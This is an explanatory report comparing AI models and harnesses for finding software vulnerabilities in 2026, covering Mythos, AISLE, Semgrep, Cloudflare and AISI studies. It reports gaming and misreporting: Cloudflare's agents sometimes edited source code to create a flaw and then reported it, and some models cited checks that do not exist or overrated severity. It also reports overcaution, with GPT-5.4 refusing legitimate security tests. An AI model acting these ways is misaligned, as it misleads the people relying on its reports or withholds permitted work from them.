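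In the May 2026 study, Dahiya and colleagues also built five web applications containing 118 known flaws and had models attack them from outside, without seeing the source code. They tested four setups, all using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The totals below add up the published results for the five applications.

| Setup | What Claude Code had to work with | Flaws found (of 118) |
|---|---|---|
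| Direct prompting | Its ordinary abilities to run commands, handle files and send web requests | 17 |
| Added tools | The same, plus browser automation and Burp Suite, a standard web-testing program | 36 |
| Guided agents | The same added tools, plus a written testing procedure for each type of flaw | 83 |
| Reasoning graph | No added tools, but fixed software steps that run the tests and confirm the findings | 68 |

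According to the paper's summary, frontier models found 4% to 8% of the flaws unaided and 10% to 19% with added tools, but the totals in the table work out to 14% and 31%. The upper figures in the summary match the results for just two of the applications, so the researchers may have written it before they tested the other three. They report that the guided agents detected over 50% of the flaws in each family. They also claim that the written procedures brought a fourfold improvement, but on the full totals, the procedures slightly more than doubled the number of flaws Claude found with the same tools.

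One of the procedures, which checks whether users can read each other's data, shows why they help so much. The agent logs in as two users and, at every address in the application that takes an account or record number, requests the first user's records while logged in as the second. It reports a flaw only if the reply contains the first user's data and a normal request by the second user does not. Without the procedure, Claude tested addresses haphazardly, lost track of which user it was logged in as, and reported "potential" flaws it had not confirmed.

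Since Claude's weights were the same in all four setups, specialized training cannot explain the rise from 36 flaws to 83. When Dahiya and colleagues replaced Claude with SuperIntel's own models in the reasoning graph, the number of confirmed flaws was similar. The experiment supports the claim in their abstract that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever". It gives much less support to their conclusion that security needs its own foundation models, because a company could get most of the benefit by writing good procedures for a general model.

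The choice of general model still mattered. With the same guided agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of the 118 flaws and made 45 false reports. It found 18 of the 20 flaws in the two smallest applications, compared with Claude's 14, but only 10 of the 45 in the largest, compared with Claude's 32. In long runs, Gemini lost track of its task and began running random tests. A written procedure seems to need a model that can follow it for a long time, an ability that the small models' classification scores don't measure.

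The procedures could also help less on unfamiliar software. The same team introduced the applications and wrote the procedures, and it used the applications both to generate training data and to test. In the published breakdown for two of the applications, every module of the reasoning graph found all the flaws assigned to it, which suggests that the procedures closely match those flaws. To check this, an outside team would need to repeat the experiment on applications new to SuperIntel.

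One clear benefit of specialized training was that SuperIntel's attack model would carry out the security tests. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate tests in two or three runs out of five and could not complete the guided procedure at all. These refusals reflect what the model is permitted to do more than its skill, and a frontier developer can address them by loosening its refusal rules, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Dahiya and colleagues also tried to include the newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos, but could not complete the runs because their requests were repeatedly denied as a possible cybersecurity risk.

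General models are unreliable at this kind of search. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a June study of six general models on plugins for the website software WordPress, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 detected 63% of the known flaws and no other model exceeded 50%. No model gave the same results in all three rounds. Simple prompts that named the type of flaw worked better than open-ended ones, so the frontier models also did best when someone had narrowed the search. The study included no security-trained model, and adding CyberPal or VulnLLM-R would make it a much harder test of small models than root-cause mapping.

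## Small and open models tested on the bugs that Claude Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a new general model, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security. It kept Mythos from the public and gave a group of technology companies early access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. Within two days the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models, most of them free to download, could recover much of the same analysis.

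The models AISLE tested had no special security training either. AISLE argues that the expertise belongs in the harness, and that a cheap general model in a good harness is enough for much of the work. AISLE has built such a harness, which can run on different companies' models, so it benefits if the choice of model matters little, whereas Anthropic benefits if that choice matters a lot.

### The stages of the work

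*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team ran the search. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated system and had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of Mythos then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and reported any it confirmed. A final copy read the reports and dropped the trivial ones.

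A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost of finding it.

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Anthropic's account runs together several tasks that depend on the model to very different degrees. He divides the work into five stages:

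- **Scanning** means going through a large codebase, often hundreds of thousands of files, to pick out the functions worth examining.
- **Detection** means seeing what is wrong with a function once it is in view.
- **Triage** means separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious the real ones are.
- **Patching** means fixing the flaw correctly.
- **Exploitation** means turning the flaw into a working attack. Defenders need this less often than the other four, mostly to judge how urgent a repair is.

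A model can be good at one stage and poor at the next, and the slowest stage, often patching, limits the whole effort. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

### AISLE's three exercises

Fort's first tests mostly measured detection. He extracted the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had described publicly and gave it to eight models in a single prompt, with no tools and no way to run code.

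The first flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system, where a function copies login data from the network into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the data fit. Fort gave the models the function and told them that the data, including the stated length, came from the network. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

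The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is much subtler. When another computer reported which bytes had arrived, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. The numbers that label the bytes wrap around to zero after reaching a maximum, so a start value far outside the normal range could seem both too low and too high at once. The programmers had assumed this could never happen, and the system crashed when it did. Fort prompted the models to consider wraparound, the hardest part to think of. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

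In the third exercise, the correct answer was that the code is safe. A short Java program places a user's text in a list between two constants, deletes the first item, and uses the second remaining item, a constant, in a database query. The program appears to put the user's text into the query, which would be a classic flaw. The table gives the eight models' results on this exercise and on a follow-up with fixed code.

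| Model | OpenBSD flaw (Fort's grade) | Safe Java program | Fixed FreeBSD function wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | wrong | 0 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | A− | right | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | wrong | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | right | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | wrong | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | right | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | wrong | 2 of 3 |
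| Qwen3 32B | F | right in 3 of 4 runs | 1 of 3 |

Fort calls this pattern jagged, meaning that the ranking of models changes from task to task and does not follow size or price. The results do look that way, but each task uses only one piece of code and he ran many of the models only once, so some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance.

Fort gave the Java program to more than 25 models. His full results are mixed, although he says that small models outperformed large ones. Several small models failed, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, while the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time. Several of the models that passed reason at length before answering, which may have mattered more than size. Fort first ran this exercise in May 2025, and he notes that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 passes it.

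The two tests on the bugs that Claude Mythos found included no frontier models, so they cannot show how much better a frontier model would have done with the same hints. They do show that a model does not need to be large or expensive to explain a fairly simple bug that someone shows it.

### False alarms on fixed code

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in the original every time but also flagged the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs. The most common argument was that a negative length could pass the new check. This is wrong because the code stores the length as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative.

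A scanner that flags two-thirds of harmless functions would be useless on a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and the scanner catches all 10. It would also raise 6,660 false alarms on the other 9,990, so only one warning in 667 would be real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each warning would need about 14 working weeks to get through them.

The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than two in three, because a function that has just been repaired still looks a lot like a vulnerable one, and Fort suspects that his prompt pushed the models toward reporting a vulnerability. GPT-OSS-120b made no errors, but three runs are too few to establish much, because a model that was wrong half the time would get all three right one time in eight.

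Fort concludes that the system around the model has to catch these errors. That is reasonable, but it means his first tests covered the easier part of the job.

### Searching and recognizing

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find a flaw without first being given the faulty function on its own. Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested three frontier models and two others that it classes as open-source on the same two flaws. Each model had eight tries with the whole file that contained the flaw and eight with only the faulty function. The prompt simply asked for the vulnerability.

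The table counts runs in which the model's main finding was correct. For OpenBSD, that means naming at least two of the three conditions that together cause the crash. For FreeBSD, it means naming the right function, with or without a full explanation.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
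| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

In total, the models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs on whole files and 63 of 80 on single functions. The figures for DeepSeek are the least certain. Semgrep reports no successes for DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function in its text, but the run-by-run record shows four. In one OpenBSD run, DeepSeek described the flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

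Finding a bug is much harder than recognizing one, even within a single file. The FreeBSD file has 1,653 lines, and a model that reads all of it has many other suspicious passages to report. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after naming a different problem.

Semgrep's results weaken AISLE's claim that models this cheap already have most of what discovery requires. But on whole files, the frontier models did about as badly as the two open models, so the results don't show that a better public model would have solved the problem. They also don't show how far ahead Mythos was, because Semgrep didn't test it. Mythos could run the programs to check whether a suspected bug was real, and Anthropic's team ran it a thousand times on OpenBSD, though those runs were spread over many files.

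A better harness can do much of the searching, leaving the model to recognize a flaw in the code it is given. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first read the file and planned how to split it into chunks. The harness then started a separate agent on each chunk, and each agent could look at other files to confirm or reject a suspicion. The plan for the FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

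With this method, Claude found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it all three times. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in every run. Neither fully reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In the best wolfSSL run, the model correctly located a missing check but misunderstood its purpose, so a developer who acted on that report might have made the wrong repair.

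Scanning a file cost less than $30. However, Vidoc started with files it knew contained a flaw, and it does not report how many false alarms came from the other chunks. Vidoc also sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the hard part is checking and ranking what the models report.

### Scanning a whole kernel

AISLE's next experiment dealt directly with the objection that somebody had to find the right code first. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that makes no attempt to guess where the flaws are and sends every file to a cheap model. It works in three steps:

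1. The model writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does and where outside data enter.
2. A second request uses the briefing, along with worked examples of common flaws, to look for vulnerabilities.
3. The model reviews each finding several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence. A final request decides whether to keep the finding.

Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times on the original file and three times on the repaired one. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the repaired function every time in the earlier test, made no such error here. The review steps seem to have helped a lot but caused some missed detections. But Fort counted only reports of that flaw, so a run could raise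 other false alarms about the repaired file and still pass.

He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took 10 hours and used only GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. After the model reviewed its own findings, hundreds remained. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with the help of coding assistants, and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years.

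The computing for all these experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. This isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's $20,000, because Mythos tested suspected flaws by running the program, while nano-analyzer left most of its findings unchecked. Fort does not say how many of the top 30 to 40 findings were real, or claim that the scanner found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. He says the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found in the encryption library OpenSSL.

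The scanner can leave people many false findings to check. In an independent rerun described in *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar used nano-analyzer to scan about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw, with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the scanner's own review. The researcher checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which was not the known flaw. At the same rate, a scan of the whole kernel would leave about 21,000 findings, though the scanner probably flags code that handles network data more often than most code.

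Neither model's first run reported the known flaw. Gemma's output cited a safety check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw, but its three rounds of review disagreed, so the scanner dropped the finding. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, Gemma caught the flaw in 17 of 17 scans and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14. A single run can therefore make a small model look better or worse than it is, which is a reason for caution about most of the results in this section.

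An extra step reduced the noise considerably by having the same model trace each finding back to a place where an attacker could supply the data, and reject the finding if there was none. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. When clearbluejar gave the step a correct report of the known flaw, it kept the report in all five runs. The improvement came entirely from the harness, as AISLE would predict, but a person still had to check the remaining findings.

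### What Mythos added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence up to June, treating exploitation and discovery separately. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

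Epoch found no benchmark for vulnerability discovery that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many vulnerabilities 21 large organizations had published. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might also have found many of these flaws with that much funding.

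The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already checked it with several AI scanners before Mythos examined it. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find.

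Epoch concludes that Mythos is better at discovery probably mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Anthropic's figures support the claim about severity. Its outside experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. In Fort's terms, Mythos may have improved triage more than detection.

Given the arithmetic on false alarms, Mythos's lower rate of them could be the more valuable improvement. But part of that improvement comes from letting Mythos run the code. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects illegal memory access, which confirms many flaws automatically. Fort gave the small models no such tool, so his tests don't show how much of the gap in false alarms a better harness could close.

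### How far open models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier. It matches each open model with an earlier closed model that had similar results and compares their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All the tests measure attack skills, so they are only indirect evidence about triage or patching.

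The lag was shorter on narrow tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 such tasks, which ranged from exercises for novices to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models fell further behind on long tasks. AISI's main test is a simulated company network in which the model has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked security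 skill or because it lost track of a long task.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, favors the second explanation. Irregular thinks the gap has less to do with basic security knowledge than with working reliably over long periods and recovering from setbacks. This fits Semgrep's results, in which models that could recognize a flaw in a single function missed it when given the whole file.

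Lower prices partly make up for the lag. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a defender could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

The lag also depends on when closed models last improved sharply. AISI's July estimate compared open models with closed ones from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had both made unusually large advances in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's AI testing center, found a wide gap that same month. On the 32-step network, the leading US models reached step 28.5 on average, the new Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best US models finished it in six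 and seven.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October and became open-weight in November, closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag was still about four or five months, and Anthropic had stronger models by then. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network.

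## Vulnerability-finding systems built around frontier models

Some of the most productive systems for finding software flaws use a general frontier model instead of a security-trained one, and their builders put the security expertise into the harness. These systems are a good test of AISLE's argument that the system matters more than the model, because a builder can change the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed.

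### From source code to tested patch

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that the internet infrastructure company built to find vulnerabilities in its own software. Cloudflare began with a 450-line set of instructions for auditing a single repository (the store of code for one project), and about six weeks later it had a harness that covered 128 repositories.

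The harness starts by choosing targets. Three agents read the repository and describe how its parts fit together and where an attacker could send in data. They also list the types of attack to try. About ten types, such as memory corruption, are built in, and the agents can add others that suit the code.

"Hunter" agents then each take one type of attack and hypothesize how it might work. Before reporting a flaw, a hunter must state who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw would let them cross. This rule eliminates reports in which the attacker already has the access that the attack would provide.

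The hunter next compiles small pieces of the program and tries to crash them in an isolated environment. Cloudflare's biggest gain in quality came from letting hunters run code this way. Each confirmed finding needs a test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified program, because agents sometimes edited the source code to make an attack work and then reported the flaw they had created. Ordinary software checks that the files named in the report exist, and another agent tries to disprove the finding.

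Removing duplicates was a large job, because comparing every pair of the 13,841 findings Cloudflare has collected would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary software therefore picks out findings that share files, functions or rare words, and a model decides only whether one fix would close several of them. Another agent checks whether an attacker could reach a flaw in Cloudflare's live systems.

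The last agent runs the test before and after applying a proposed patch. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If it still fails, or the agent finds the patch has broken something else, the software blocks the change. A person reviews every patch before it goes in.

Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and a different one to check them, so that the second does not share the first one's blind spots. The search is still far from complete, since a single run of the original instructions found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and repeated runs of the full harness keep finding new ones.

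### What these systems have found

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, was the largest public test of such systems. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, explains that teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, $50,000 for each finalist, so the teams could build on commercial frontier models.

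DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams together found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code. They patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. DARPA's results page gives higher rates, 86% found and 68% patched. Those rates match 54 and 43 out of 63, so the two sources probably differ only in how many planted flaws they count.

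DARPA's figure of about $152 is the cost per successful task, which could be proving that a flaw existed, patching it or assessing a report. Finding and fixing one flaw could therefore involve several tasks. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, though some of that paid for repeated work because seven teams were searching the same code. Only $82,000 went on language models. Most of the rest was presumably for conventional computing, such as running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashes.

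Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second in the competition, reports that its system, Buttercup, made over 100,000 requests to language models and was more than 90% accurate. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. Both the models and the harnesses improved between the semifinal and the final, so we can't tell from the competition which mattered more.

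The finalists then looked for vulnerabilities in software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Google has built separate systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Big Sleep, from its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, found a memory flaw in SQLite in 2024 before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025, Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. CodeMender, which Google introduced that October, uses Gemini models to write patches and check that they do not break anything. Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one first.

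Project Glasswing is much larger. Anthropic's partners use Mythos on their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had scanned more than 1,000 of those projects. It also reported that a recent release from one partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, had contained over five times as many patches as usual. By November 2, Anthropic's count of possible flaws in open-source software had reached 37,966. Outsiders can't measure the partners' results in the same way, because companies often patch their own products without announcing who found the flaw, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

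AISLE has the strongest published record among the smaller companies. Fort reports that by April 2026 it had been credited with 15 CVE records in the encryption library OpenSSL and five in curl. AISLE found all 12 flaws fixed in one OpenSSL security release. Both projects are hard targets that many people had already searched, and their acceptance of AISLE's reports is better evidence than a company's own count of suspected flaws.

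AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later put the total at over 275 and ranked the company ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI. That ranking may be out of date, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic by November 9. AISLE has also changed models often, so its total does not measure how much each model contributed.

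### Changing one part and keeping the other

Semgrep has published the most useful tests of swapping models and harnesses. Its benchmark covers insecure direct object references (IDORs), in which an application lets a user open someone else's record by changing the record's number. The vulnerable code lacks a permission check but contains no obviously dangerous command.

Semgrep's harness, Multimodal, uses conventional program analysis to list the places where an application accepts requests, then gives them to a language model one at a time. Semgrep found that models searching alone missed up to 90% of those places. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found 12.6% of the known flaws with a detailed prompt and 43.5% inside the harness. The share of its reports that were correct hardly changed, going from 71.4% to 69.4%. As in the tests on the bugs that Mythos found,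 the model was much better at judging code than at deciding where to look.

Ten days later, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) added open-weight models. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The middle column gives each model's score in a simple agent or in its developer's coding agent, with the same prompt but without Semgrep's list of places to look.

| Model | Without Semgrep's harness | With Semgrep's harness |
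|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 39 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 (listed jointly with 4.7) | 53 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 23 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (open-weight) | 22 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 61 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B (open-weight) | 18 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | 17 | not tested |

The harness raised GPT-5.5's score by 41 points and Opus 4.8's by 25, while switching models within the harness changed the score by only eight. Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 without the harness but lower with it, so a builder who chose the model that scored higher on its own would have ended up with the weaker system.

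GLM-5.2's win over Claude Code is the less certain result, though it drew the most attention. Semgrep gives the lead as seven points, apparently by averaging the two Claude scores. The lead over Opus 4.6 was two points, on one type of flaw and in one run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing center, rated the model's security skills as equal to those of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on narrow tasks. By August, GLM-5.2 scored 26.8 on Semgrep's benchmark, compared with 36.4 for Claude Opus 4.7. A better argument for GLM-5.2 is its low price, which in June was about 17 cents per flaw found.

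A harness does not always help a model find more flaws. In Claude Security, Anthropic's own harness, Opus 4.8 found 12.2% of the flaws, about the same as with only a prompt. Each real flaw cost $72.55 to find, compared with $0.62 in Semgrep's harness. The comparison understates Claude Security's efficiency because Claude Security looks for many types of vulnerability and Semgrep scored only one.

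The same problem affects the August result for Mythos, which Semgrep could use only inside Claude Security. Semgrep (2026) reports that Mythos found 13.9% of the known flaws, while Semgrep's harness found 59.9%. About 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, against 57.5% for Semgrep's harness, so a team using Semgrep's harness would have more false alarms to check. Testing Mythos in Semgrep's harness would show much more about the model, but nobody has published such a test.

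Semgrep sells the harness that repeatedly ranks first, and some of the harness's advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. Semgrep had earlier reported that the harness found seven to eight times as many flaws as a model alone. When Semgrep improved the prompt for the models, their results roughly doubled and the advantage fell to 3.5 times.

Its advantage was also small on the hardest code. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models searched a repository with 27 known IDORs, and all five missed the same 19. Semgrep's harness recovered two of those. The models found missing checks in the code for downloading files, the textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake in the code for documents and prompts, and listing every place to look helps little if the model doesn't recognize the flaw.

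Combining models does not reliably catch the flaws that a single model misses. In Semgrep's test, pooling the results of all five models added just one flaw to the best model's total. SRLabs, a security research company, got more benefit from combining models in two other codebases, where each model caught different classes of flaw and a small second model added useful coverage. The results may differ because SRLabs looked at many types of vulnerability and Semgrep at only one. Cloudflare also reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code.

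Other reports from builders are less controlled. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, describes an experiment on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A local model found it every time with a simple harness that went through the code file by file. This result supports AISLE, but it covers only one flaw. Tenable, a security company with access to Mythos, reports that its earlier agents could not find and prove unknown flaws. It built a new harness when it adopted Mythos, so its experience can't separate the effects of the two.

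### Whether better models need simpler harnesses

AISLE claims, in Fort's words, that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fort says AISLE got its best results with models from companies other than Anthropic. AISLE also cites Semgrep's June benchmark, in which the top two scores came from a harness.

That benchmark supports the narrower claim that a good harness can matter more than the choice between two frontier models of the same period. It is weaker evidence about the difference between generations. In July 2026, Semgrep found that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 both with a prompt and inside the harness, so the choice of model still affected the result when the harness stayed the same.

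A counterargument to AISLE comes from Clint Gibler, who leads security work at OpenAI. He argues that a better model can match or beat earlier results with less scaffolding (another word for the harness), though good scaffolding still improves a better model. OpenAI sells models and so benefits from this argument, but Semgrep, which sells scaffolding, quotes him with approval.

The best evidence for this reply is Claude Opus 5's score of 65.6 with only a prompt, in results that Semgrep published on August 14, 2026. That was higher than either system using Semgrep's harness had scored in June. It suggests that a company that had spent months building a harness around Opus 4.8 could have done better by waiting for Opus 5 and writing a good prompt.

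But eleven days later, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gave Opus 5 a score of 51.0, just below what Opus 4.8 had reached with the harness. Semgrep does not explain the change, but it mentions that its scores depended on the rule for matching a model's reports to the known flaws, which may be the reason. By either score, Opus 5 matched most or all of the improvement that the harness had given Opus 4.8.

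The choice between the two figures also affects Semgrep's main conclusion in the later post. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three harnesses as in the worst, which Semgrep calls a bigger effect than any difference between models. With the later figure for Opus 5, the best model working alone found 5.7 times as many flaws as the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With the earlier figure, the ratio is 8.8. The harness and the model therefore seem to have effects of similar size on this benchmark, at least when the models range from very cheap to the best available.

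A harness still helped the newest models. In the August test, the best system, which used a harness, found 72.2% of the known flaws, while the best model working alone found 38.2%.

Cloudflare's experience suggests that the parts of a harness that manage and check agents' work are likely to outlast the conventional scanners connected to it. In a month of runs, Cloudflare's hunters never used the Semgrep scanner available to them. They read and ran the code instead. But the harness grew from one set of instructions into two multistage systems, because it had to save work when a run crashed, compare findings across repositories, and keep agents from approving their own reports. A smarter model would still need these functions, though it might make fewer mistakes for the checks to catch.

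Parts of a system that make up for a model's weak judgment are more likely to become unnecessary as models improve. Semgrep's list of places to look may be one of them, if later models search more thoroughly on their own. Builders who can easily swap models, as Microsoft can with its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, benefit from new models without having to guess which parts will become unnecessary.

### The patching backlog

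Finding more flaws with a better model or harness helps little if nobody fixes them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck's November review of Anthropic's public ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 sent to the projects' maintainers. From early September to early November, Anthropic's total of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

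The number of patches is probably higher than 217. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes patches whether or not the maintainers replied to its reports. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement for its products. Even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. The Next Web put the number patched in May at 97. If the two counts are comparable, patching has sped up a lot since then but still lags far behind reporting.

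Human review of candidate flaws is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The service scans projects that ask for it and sends them the findings directly. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. This gets reports out faster, but it leaves much of the checking to maintainers, who also have to write the fixes.

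curl shows what that can involve. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision. Anthropic's overall figure is much better, with outside reviewers judging 94.2% of findings valid. But they had examined only about 17% of all the findings, and the figure counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid.

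Severity ratings cause similar trouble. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's outside experts had agreed with Mythos's ratings much more often, perhaps because they know less than maintainers do about how people use the software. If almost every finding is rated high or critical, the rating does little to help a maintainer decide what to fix first.

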